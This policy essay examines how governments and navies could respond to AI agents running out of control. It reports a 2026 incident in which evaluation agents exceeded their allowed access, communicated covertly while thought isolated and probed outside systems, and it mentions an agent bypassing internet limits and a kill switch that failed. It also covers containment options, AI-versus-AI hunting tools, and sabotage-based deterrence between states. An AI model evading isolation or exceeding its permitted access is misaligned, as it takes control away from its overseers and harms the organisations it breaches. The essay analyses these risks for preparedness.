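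Other notifications took longer. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). If the earliest breach was in April, the public learned of it at least three months later. In September the Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer. Governments can therefore be among the victims, and they shouldn't have to wait for a company to finish its investigation before they check their own systems.

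As enacted in 2025, California's Senate Bill 53 gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. The deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so in a case like July's, the nine days before OpenAI identified its agents wouldn't count. The law also counts only severe incidents as critical, so an attack that injured nobody might not qualify.

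In Washington, the president's Super Intelligence Force is drafting protocols for companies to warn the government, according to the White House account that NDTV carried. These warnings would be more useful to a defence staff if companies sent them before they knew the cause. But a company might hesitate to admit a possible fault to a body that also plans to coordinate law enforcement. One solution is for companies to send a short alert within hours, which prosecutors couldn't use against them, and a full report later.

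The government may also learn what a model can do before the model causes trouble. Executive order 14409 set up a classified government assessment within a largely voluntary approach to frontier AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). A navy could learn from an assessment which models can break into its networks, but not whether one is currently doing so.

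### Attribution

OpenAI needed nine days from the start of the attack to conclude that its own agents were probably behind it. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise allowed a week between the attack and its attribution to rogue agents, which was a slightly optimistic assumption. OpenAI was also running the agents in its own evaluation, an advantage that a government would lack. Without the developer's help, investigators would have had to work backwards from the damage.

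In the United States, Presidential Policy Directive 41, issued in 2016, put the Justice Department, acting through the FBI, in charge of investigating significant cyber incidents. The Department of Homeland Security helped the victims, and the intelligence agencies supported both departments. This arrangement suits attacks by people. Investigating an attack by software also requires people who understand the model, and participants in RAND's exercise told Smith and colleagues that most of them work for AI companies. The participants were unsure how the government should get this expertise, and some suggested either an internal team or a quick way to work with the companies.

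A developer has the logs and expertise to investigate an incident, but it also has reasons to blame someone else. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) gave an outside account of the July attack. It described about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 that joined the attack. The report came out 46 days after the attack began, which is quick for research but far too slow for a commander. Commanders still lack a small group of independent analysts with clearance, agreements with the companies, and access to the logs within a day.

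Investigators who find the origin of an attack may still not know its motive. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. People who saw only the attack might reasonably have suspected theft or sabotage. A government that mistook the agents' purpose could respond much too strongly or against the wrong target.

### Isolating the systems

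Gruetzemacher makes motive the basis of his response. In an adversarial incident, an AI deliberately resists human control and adapts to what people do. In an accidental one, control fails because of the way systems interact, for example when many agents compete for electricity or money faster than people can intervene. He recommends gradually stronger measures against an adversary and automatic "circuit breakers" for accidents, like the halts that stop trading when share prices collapse. Each approach has three levels of severity:

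| Severity | Against an adversarial AI | For an accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic off switches, closed test environments, points at which a person must approve |
| 1 | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks |
| 2 | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic damage | Shutdowns across several countries |

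The July attack fits neither column well. The agents weren't trying to seize control. Gruetzemacher would expect an accident to stop once people break the connections between systems, but these agents had found a way to communicate while the developer believed they were isolated. They might have found another if an automatic switch had closed the first. Planners would do better to choose measures by whether the agents adapt to countermeasures, which staff can observe within hours, than by the agents' motive, which took weeks to establish after this attack.

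Gruetzemacher also distinguishes containment from neutralisation. Containment stops the agents from operating freely by denying them things they depend on, such as data centres, networks and electricity. Neutralisation removes them before anyone reconnects the systems. A navy that reconnected its networks without neutralising the agents could reactivate dormant copies.

Authority to stop an AI agent depends mainly on who owns the machines. A company can stop its own agents, as OpenAI did on 20 September when it ended a training run in which an agent had got round a limit on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). But the attempt can fail. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a start-up that had to pause its testing after a "kill switch"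 failed to stop an agent. An armed force can disconnect its own networks, but it has to decide in advance which commander may do so without asking permission.

The law is least clear when a customer's agents are running out of control in a private data centre. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. Congress wrote it for telephone and telegraph lines, so a president would have to interpret it broadly to cover rented computers. A president might also not want to proclaim a threat of war over an American company's software. A narrower power to order specific computing facilities to shut down for a few days, with court review, would suit the problem better.

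Having only some of the capabilities needed for a response may be of little use. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities against scenarios for four kinds of AI crisis, and found that some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13, with no substitutes. If each of the 12 worked nine times out of ten and they failed independently, all of them would work together only about 28% of the time. The pilot is weak evidence, because the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities it had listed, each at most twice, and used deliberately severe scenarios. But it suggests that a ministry should test the whole sequence of a response, because each part could score well even when the full response is likely to fail.

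### Communications and recovery

Each armed service controls radio and satellite links that don't depend on the public internet, but its contact with civilians is more vulnerable. A fleet's duty officer would normally phone or email an engineer at an AI company, a port manager or an electricity supplier, which may be impossible or unsafe if agents have entered the telephone network. AI can also imitate voices, so the officer needs a way to check who has answered. A cheap remedy would be a short list of people at the main companies and ministries, with separate means of contact and agreed code words, which staff could test every month.

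Restoring civilian infrastructure is mostly the job of its owners and civil emergency agencies, though armed forces can lend them generators, engineers, ships and transport. Participants in the Robot Insurgency exercise wanted to know what harm their emergency measures would do, but nobody could tell them. Gruetzemacher warns that a widespread loss of digital systems could break supply chains, and that a power loss could shut down life-support equipment.

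He concludes from this that preparing for recovery makes it easier to order containment. A minister who knows that hospitals have a week's fuel and that food distributors can work on paper is more likely to approve a shutdown in time. He puts food, medicines and spare power capacity first. Spending on them would also help after a storm or an ordinary cyberattack.

Britain already measures its general readiness for emergencies through its National Capabilities Assessment. In 2026 the assessment covered 23 response capabilities and for the first time used a "red team" to look for weaknesses. But the country's risk register treats AI as a chronic problem that makes other risks worse, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The risk assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away or below a minimum likelihood. A sudden AI emergency therefore has no obvious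 place in the system, although many of the 23 capabilities would help in one.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) offers a checklist for comparing countries on whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have explicit arrangements for working together, whether they have held exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, and whether anyone reviews incidents afterwards. These are sensible minimum requirements that outsiders can check, but a country could meet all of them and still have no power to switch off a data centre.

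### RAND's last-resort options

If AI agents had spread around the world and threatened a government's survival, isolating a few data centres would not be enough. Vermeer considered three measures that the United States might take alone, quickly and with global effect. He deliberately left out attempts to deter or persuade the AI, and local measures such as cutting power to data centres. His pessimistic conclusions therefore don't apply to the more modest measures that most plans would use first.

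The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 150 detonations to produce a strong effect over a tenth of the world's land. The damage is very hard to predict, because buildings shield the equipment inside them and data centres may be among the better-protected ones. The pulse would also cripple the power and communications that people would need to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers couldn't tell the operation from a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer thinks this option could make sense only if a rogue AI threatened the existence of the US government or of humanity, and only if the pulse damaged the AI more than it damaged people's ability to fight back.

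Shutting down the internet would kill fewer people directly but might not work. The internet cannot be switched off from one place. One possible target is the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since American organisations run most of its central servers and organisations in allied countries run the rest. But that system exists for people's convenience, and a capable AI might not need it. Physically disconnecting the main exchange points would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and the network would probably route traffic around them. Even a successful shutdown would leave the AI running on the machines it had already reached, and the people trying to remove it would have no internet.

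The third measure is to release other AI against the rogue AI. One type would spread and use up the computing power the rogue needed, while another would search for the rogue and delete it. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other two measures. The hunting type might have an advantage, because its owners could run it in large data centres while the rogue had to steal computing time. Nobody has shown that such a tool would work. Restraints strong enough to keep a hunting AI under human control might leave it too weak to defeat the rogue, and loosening them might let it escape control too.

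Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is reliable and that each could cause severe harm. He recommends research into alternatives, coordination with other countries before a crisis, and above all prevention. A defence ministry therefore can't skip early preparation on the assumption that it could take drastic action later. The options with the greatest reach are the least likely to be worth using, which makes fast notification and local isolation more valuable.

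### Contact with other states

Agents can cross borders in seconds, and a government that tries to stop them abroad must either get the other country's help or be willing to violate its sovereignty. China is the hardest case, and players in every run of the Robot Insurgency wanted a back channel to Beijing.

On 25 September 2026, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement on 26 September called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

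The different names may not matter, but a disagreement about what counts as an incident would. The US government now uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind, so the American title doesn't show whether the channel is for ordinary software faults or only for something like the July attack. If each side reports only what it considers serious, the other will find it hard to tell whether silence means that nothing has happened. The two governments could start with a short list of events that always require a call, such as agents leaving their developer's computers and entering systems in the other country.

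A channel also needs people on duty who know each other and can reach someone with authority. Military hotlines are a useful precedent, but an officer who answers one may know nothing about AI models, and the engineers who understand them work for companies. The two sides could rehearse with an invented incident that embarrasses neither. They would have to decide how much technical evidence to share, since details that prove an attack came from a runaway agent may also help the other side build a weapon.

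Such a channel can't make either side believe the other. If Washington called to report that American agents had escaped and were inside Chinese power stations, Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack, with the escape as an excuse. A record of prompt and accurate reports about small incidents would make the call more credible, which is a good reason to use the channel often and to begin with cases that turn out to be harmless.

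### Rules for using force

Existing ideas of self-defence allow a captain to shoot down a drone that is about to hit the ship, whether a person or an AI is controlling it. They are much less helpful when AI agents are running in a data centre in a neutral or friendly country whose government did nothing wrong and may not know they are there.

Bombing the building would be a use of force against that country. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers would disagree about whether the actions of a company's runaway software could count as one. They would also ask whether the host government had refused to help or hadn't had time. A plan should therefore require an attempt to contact the host government first, and specify how long commanders must wait for an answer.

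Within a country's own borders, disconnecting a data centre is usually a matter of policing and property. An American commander has no general authority to enter a private one and do this, and the owner would often disconnect it on request. Force may be needed if people inside refuse, or if the agents control machines that can injure those who approach. Governments could settle much of this beforehand by agreeing with the largest operators on who may enter and how staff would verify an order.

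Decisions about the most destructive measures belong with the head of government. The armed forces still need to prepare advice on them, so that nobody improvises an electromagnetic attack without reliable information. Commanders also need rules for smaller cyber operations, such as deleting hostile agents from a foreign company's computers. Those operations are more likely than an air strike, and a mistaken one could shut down a hospital.

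### What armed forces can add to private expertise

Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have privately worked through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts banking, telecommunications, power or water, according to an Axios report relayed by Tom's Hardware. They have also considered how to explain a major incident to Congress, which they think might try to slow or halt AI development. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company's teams discuss a range of possible events and don't treat them as inevitable.

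Private companies, rather than armed forces, own the models, the data centres and most of the logs, and they employ most of the people who understand them. They also did the public work of tracing the July attack. Mengesha and colleagues found that governments were least ready to use the capabilities closest to private AI infrastructure. When they counted only measures that could decide the outcome by themselves, containing deployed models ranked first, at 32% of scenarios, and general mobilisation of institutions fell to 4%. These figures come from the same small pilot, but it makes sense that switching off the agents would matter more than mobilising institutions.

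Under most of the other rules that Mengesha and colleagues tried, however, mobilising institutions and acting with other countries came near the top. A company can't command a port, negotiate with Beijing, authorise force, order a competitor to shut down or protect military networks that its staff have no permission to enter. If agents reached a navy's logistics software, the navy would have to isolate the software and supply its ships without it. Even if an attempt to contain the agents came too late, as some critics believe any response would, people would still need fuel, medicines and transport.

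In most incidents the armed forces should therefore support a civilian agency and the companies, and take the lead only on their own systems and in the use of force. Some military planners might want a larger role, but most navies would need time to prepare even for this one. A ministry could quickly test its readiness by joining one of the companies' exercises with the staff who would be on duty in a real incident, and asking the company to notify it of a mock incident at three on a Sunday morning.

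## Planning for a rival state that gets there first

A rival's AI could be dangerous even if it did exactly what its owners intended. Much defence planning assumes that the first state with transformative AI would gain a military lead that others couldn't close. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most contests, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome those weapons too.

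The assumption holds only if AI makes its owner much stronger and the owner benefits before anyone catches up. The second claim is harder to defend. According to the security news site The Cipher Brief, some estimates put openly released Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones, and Epoch AI puts them about seven months behind. China also has models it doesn't release, so the true gap could be smaller or larger. Armed forces take years to turn AI into an advantage in battle, so a seven-month lead could disappear before the leader fielded anything.

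### How a lead could become military power

Faster weapons research is the most far-reaching possibility. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI that makes undersea sensing progress ten times faster, so that navies can no longer assume that missile submarines will stay hidden. This could happen only if a shortage of researchers' time were the main thing slowing the field. Sea trials and production also take time, and better software shortens them less. Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of AI's effect on science. They contrast Microsoft's aim of fitting 250 years of chemistry into 25 with a warning from the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan that AI could slow science by making flawed theories useful for longer. A rival could copy a stolen design in months, but both the rival and the inventor would need years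 to build a network of sensors.

Cyber superiority could come sooner because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI-enabled cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a state's critical infrastructure. The attacker's AI would have to find weaknesses faster than the defender repaired them, and do so much damage that the victim couldn't recover or retaliate. A rival seven months behind could probably find and fix many of the same weaknesses seven months later. The advantage would therefore be brief unless the leading state used it, which gives that state a reason to strike early.

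Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) describe four contests that AI could change: cyber offence against defence, hiding against finding, quantity against quality, and centralised against decentralised command. A state could lead in one and lag in another, although Pruet and colleagues observe that the best models have tended to improve at many tasks at once.

In automated command, AI would plan operations and direct forces faster than human staffs can. Pruet and colleagues explain the possible advantage using "traps", moves that look attractive but prove harmful several decisions later. A side whose AI could plan ten decisions ahead could set traps that an opponent who planned six ahead would never see. But the AI would have to plan that well despite false and missing information, and the side using it would need commanders who trusted it and networks that survived. The Cipher Brief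 points out that most military AI works only with an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut. Although a rival could copy the software within months, reorganising headquarters around it would take years, so the advantage might go to the state that adopted AI fastest, even if another state invented it.

Economic growth would give the leader an advantage more slowly, but that advantage could last longer. Pruet and colleagues cite a model by Epoch AI in which world productivity doubles in three years if AGI needs a training run 2,500 times larger than any so far. To benefit more than its rivals, the leader would have to own enough chips to replace a great deal of human work and keep most of the gains at home. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary gains from advantages that reinforce themselves. A rival that could buy chips might catch up within a few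 years, while one without access to them might fall further behind each year.

All four advantages would be larger if AI took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an "intelligence recursion" and imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. They argue that even if overall progress were only ten times faster than today, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A seven-month lead would then equal nearly six years of ordinary progress. The rival might start its own recursion seven months later, but it would be very vulnerable in the meantime.

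In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, an analyst at RAND, instead expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, with many discoveries taking years to test and manufacture. If he is right, there would be no single moment at which one state could dominate the rest. This disagreement about speed matters more than any other in the debate, because a short lead is decisive only if progress is very fast.

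### Racing, and when it makes both sides less safe

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations. The first was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as MeriTalk reported. The proposal follows naturally from the belief that the first country to acquire AGI would gain a lasting advantage. A year later Congress instead took the much smaller step of creating a Pentagon committee, which has no budget.

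Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a US government project to build superintelligence, although they take the technology as seriously as the project's supporters do. They picture a desert compound that satellites could easily observe, with many Chinese nationals among its researchers. China would have reason to attack it because the United States might succeed, or might lose control of what it built. Companies already finance several projects with the same aim, so it is also less clear what a government programme would add.

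This is an example of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other's response leaves both worse off. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) present a small mathematical model of it in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In it, two states each choose whether to develop AGI steadily or to rush and take less care, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one of them develops AGI first.

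These numbers are invented to illustrate the model. The first state to reach AGI gains 12 and the second gains 2. If both states rush or neither does, each has an even chance of being first. If only one rushes, it has an 80% chance. If either state rushes, both lose the same amount, because runaway AI or a war would harm them both. If that loss is 1, a state that rushes while its rival does not can expect 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 − 1 = 9.

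| What the two states do | Shared loss of 1 | Shared loss of 5 | Shared loss of 1, but second place is worth 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both go steadily | 7 each | 7 each | 11 each |
| One rushes, the other doesn't | 9 for the one that rushes, 3 for the other | 5 for the one that rushes, −1 for the other | 10.6 for the one that rushes, 9.4 for the other |
| Both rush | 6 each | 2 each | 10 each |

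When the shared loss is 1, each state does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and get 6, although both could have had 7 by going steadily. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and each state could put little trust in the other's promise to go steadily because the other would gain by breaking it.

When the shared loss is 5, a state that expects its rival to go steadily has no reason to rush, because rushing would get it 5 instead of 7. If it expects the rival to rush, it should rush too, because it would get 2 instead of −1. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Both states prefer that neither rushes, but each needs enough confidence in the other to go steadily, so inspections and talks can help.

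Let *A* be the value of coming first, *B* the value of coming second, *c* the shared loss, and *x* the chance that a state proceeding steadily beats a rival that rushes. Abraham and colleagues show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. In the first two columns the left side is 0.3 × 10, or 3, so the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the shared loss reaches 3.

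The last column covers preparing to withstand a rival's lead. A state that can restore its power grid and supply its ships without its usual networks has less to fear from coming second. If both states prepared in this way and second place became worth 10, the left side of the formula would fall to 0.6, and neither would gain by rushing against a steady rival, even though the shared loss is still only 1. Unlike the rushing in the first column, this preparation makes neither side less safe. The improvement has to be large, however, because with these numbers the temptation to rush disappears only when second place is worth more than about 8.7.

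Abraham and colleagues also model states that choose a policy and keep to it over many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each. For both to stay patient, steady development has to be worth more than rushing in the rounds before AGI arrives. In the first column, it has to be worth 0.22 more per round if the chance of AGI in a round is 10%, and 2 more if the chance is 50%. The nearer AGI seems, the harder it is to keep both sides patient, which suggests that governments should negotiate early.

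The model assumes that both governments agree on all these numbers. Washington might instead believe the first column and Beijing the second, and each would then misread the other's choices. The model also leaves out the option to attack, which Burdette and Demelash consider in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The paper, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, finds that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable first-mover advantage. Much the same beliefs support a Manhattan Project.

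### How deterrence by sabotage is meant to work

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the temptation to attack a rival's AI projects as a deterrent. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, no major power attempts AI dominance because each expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

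States first have to find out what their rivals are doing. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily. Spies can learn the rest from the people who work there. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to let a state watch most companies' projects.

States must also be able to stop what they see. The proposal arranges the means in a ladder:

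1. Spy on the project and its staff.
2. Sabotage it secretly, for example by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Attack its cooling or power supply openly through computer networks.
4. Bomb the data centre or its power station.
5. Threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A state could defend against all this by building a data centre underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Insiders and hackers could still get in. An attack of the kind on the fourth rung has already happened. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, although its aim was not to stop a superintelligence project.

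Finally, states need a red line, an activity that would provoke sabotage. The main candidate is an intelligence recursion, because it could give one state a decisive lead and could escape that state's control. To keep the standoff stable, governments would explain the escalation ladder to one another, build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. They would leave ordinary commercial services alone. AI inspectors might one day check a rival's code and report only whether it complied, without revealing secrets.

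The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose, because a nuclear power retaliates after an attack, whereas a state that followed this proposal would strike before its rival had attacked anyone. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference and compare the policy to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope the policy will hold for some years, until governments can verify each other's work.

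### Whether the threat would work

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, tested the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. It found the most serious problem in the red line. AI could take over research gradually, so a rival might never see a step large enough to justify an attack. Training a model for ordinary programming also makes it better at AI research, and developers can improve a model after training. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat.

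In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford also compares sabotage with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is a clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threat. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite projections that recursive AI self-improvement would need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

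The cyber example is weaker than it looks because the vague threat is attached to an obvious event, the failure of the power grid. Nobody outside a laboratory would notice the week in which AI began to do most of the laboratory's research. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that governments could reduce this uncertainty by talking regularly, but the arrangement would then depend on the cooperation that the threat was supposed to produce.

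Critics also doubt that sabotage can stop a project. MIRI notes that the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. Developers who discover tampering can return to an earlier copy of the model. In two series of tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development without halting it. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that finished first might also be able to block such sabotage or strikes.

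Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful without preventing superintelligence. It would slow a reckless project, raise its costs, and show the rival that worse might follow. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that deterrence would slow progress rather than permanently halt it, and counts the delay as a benefit. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time but a weaker defence of deterrence, because a government that expects to dominate the world may accept a delay of a year or two. MIRI concludes that the threat would be strong enough only if it included the fifth rung, attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Those are also the attacks most likely to start a general war.

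Wildeford and his colleague Oscar Delaney also object that victims may be unable to tell who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, because the risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace it. Yet they also want early sabotage to communicate "rising discomfort" to a rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends some cyberattacks because training runs often go wrong anyway, which would help disguise an attack. A developer that mistook the attack for a software fault would miss the warning, so states can't easily hide an attack and also use it to send a message.

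Rehman and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja think such complaints are really about the race itself, which would tempt states to attack even if nobody had named the policy. They have a point, because Burdette and Demelash trace the risk to leaders' beliefs about AGI. But an announced threat could make matters worse by giving developers a reason to disperse and conceal their work. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking, states could threaten them only with missiles.

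### Agreeing to hold back

States could agree to limit AI or to limit attacks on it. The simplest limit on AI would be a voluntary halt when it reaches certain capabilities, such as hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss this because armed forces want those capabilities and because neither side could check that the other had stopped. MIRI would set the limit much earlier, by restricting the manufacture of advanced chips or the number that one data centre may hold. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge what a model might do after further training. However, the limit would also delay the benefits of advanced AI, and a government that doubted the danger would have little reason to accept it.

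Mazarr proposes the second kind, a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. He admits the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He would add better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and above all resilience, including protected infrastructure and practice at working with degraded systems. The aim is to make sure neither side could win by striking suddenly.

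In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly propose preparing to withstand an adversary's advances rather than trying to win the race or slow it. A July 2026 RAND paper adds that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI might still pull ahead later if it managed the risks better.

The two camps disagree about protecting data centres. Mazarr wants to disperse, defend and harden them so that nobody is tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to stay vulnerable, because a fortified data centre suggests that its owner is about to try for dominance. Which advice is better depends on how fast AI improves. Pruet and colleagues describe a state that is permanently behind and must decide whether to attack. If AI's benefits come gradually, the lagging state loses more by attacking than by waiting,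 and protection reassures everyone. If they come abruptly, it may prefer to attack before the leader finishes its defences.

A navy can avoid part of this argument by starting with its own communications and supplies, because backup systems at a port look much less like a bid for dominance than a buried supercomputer does.

### The dispute over slowing down

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's digital and AI chief, rejected a slowdown on 23 September, hours before Xi Jinping was due in the United States. He said that American companies were ahead and that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk.

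"Unilateral" is a poor description of Amodei's proposal. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) lists his steps as outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step without waiting for others. Stanley's objection applies better to the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the same day, which would pause advanced AI development until safeguards were in place, though Sanders also wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause. Industry coordination is the hard case, because American companies that slowed down together before China agreed to anything would give up some of their lead.

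It is also doubtful that a pause would amount to "disarmament". Stanley said that up to two million people a week now use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, and that about 80,000 people in the department used AI before the platform existed. Those people would keep their tools if companies took longer to develop the next ones. If armed forces need years to absorb a model, as The Cipher Brief argues, a pause of a few months would do the Pentagon little harm in the short run. It could do a great deal of harm if a recursion were close, but Hendrycks and colleagues think that loss of control is most likely during a recursion.

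In terms of the payoff table, Stanley's position makes sense if coming first is worth much more than coming second and the shared danger is small. Amodei's makes sense if the danger is large and China can be persuaded of it. President Trump sided with Stanley and argued that China would benefit from American restrictions. The incident channel that followed his summit with Xi doesn't limit what either country may build.

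### What is known of Chinese military writing

The case for racing and the case for sabotage both depend on what Chinese planners expect from AGI. Chinese military writers discuss "intelligent" warfare at length, and the 2019 defence white paper describes it without mentioning AGI. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) reported that some Chinese military thinkers expected combat to become too fast for humans to follow. This idea concerns automated command and doesn't require AGI.

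Evidence about official expectations is mostly second-hand. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts don't currently see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and consider the spread and use of AI as important as having the best model. According to The Cipher Brief, the US intelligence community said in its 2026 threat assessment that China aims to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. That is compatible with Mazarr's account, because a country can pursue leadership through wide adoption without expecting a single decisive breakthrough.

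Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of superintelligence as American ones. If Mazarr is right that those analysts don't expect AGI to be decisive, an American threat to sabotage Chinese data centres might persuade Beijing that it is in a decisive race. If he is wrong, and Chinese commanders privately expect AGI to settle the contest, American restraint would be much riskier than he suggests.

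To distinguish between these possibilities, intelligence analysts could check whether Chinese staff colleges teach AGI as a distinct event or as one more stage of automation, and whether military exercises include attacks on data centres. A programme to move large AI facilities underground would be harder to interpret, since China might be preparing to race or might just fear American sabotage.

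## What navies have written into their plans

In their published plans, navies treat a rival's progress in AI mainly as a reason to adopt the technology faster. The US Navy issued two such plans in July 2026, one on how the fleet should use data and AI and the other on the science the Navy funds. Both use the term "artificial intelligence" because they came out before the October order, which Simkins reported, to use "super intelligence" instead.

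### The cycle from data to effect

Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao signed the *Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence* for the Navy and Marine Corps, effective immediately, according to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026). Stuart Wagner, then the department's AI chief, had promised the strategy for autumn 2025. He complained in Breaking Defense's *New Navy-Marine AI and data strategy coming this fall* (2025) that large amounts of sensor data sat unused aboard ships and aircraft, and that the Navy couldn't turn data into new tactics or software fast enough for a war with China.

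Cao's answer is a procedure called the Bits2Effects Cycle. Barrett (2026) lists its five stages:

1. **Collection.** Sensors, weapons and vehicles save their data automatically instead of discarding it.
2. **Transport.** The data moves to computers that can process it, often from a ship with a poor connection.
3. **Classification and access.** Software increasingly applies the security markings that determine who may see the data.
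4. **Development.** Trained staff use the data to build a new model, analysis or tool.
5. **Testing and use.** Crews receive the result, and the data they generate by using it goes back into the cycle.

The Navy will judge the cycle by its Mean Time to Effect, the average time between capturing new data and producing a military response. Suppose a destroyer's radar software mistakes a new type of drone for a bird. These invented figures show how long a correction might take:

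| Stage | Hours now | Hours with automatic security markings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Save the radar recordings | 2 | 2 |
| Send them ashore over a weak satellite link | 30 | 30 |
| Decide who may see them | 60 | 4 |
| Retrain the software | 40 | 40 |
| Test it and install it on ships | 36 | 36 |
| Total | 168 | 112 |

The correction initially takes a week. Doubling the engineers' speed would save 20 hours, while automating security markings would save 56. The Navy means to use the measure to make comparisons like this. Each stage depends on the one before it, as MeriTalk explains, so the times show where work is delayed.

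However, an average can hide a serious problem. Nine corrections that took 20 hours each and one that took 1,500 would also average 168 hours, and the slow one might be the one that mattered. Timing starts only when somebody captures the data, so the average excludes any threat that no sensor recorded. More importantly, the average measures only how quickly the Navy acts, so a wrong correction that reached the fleet in ten hours would improve the score.

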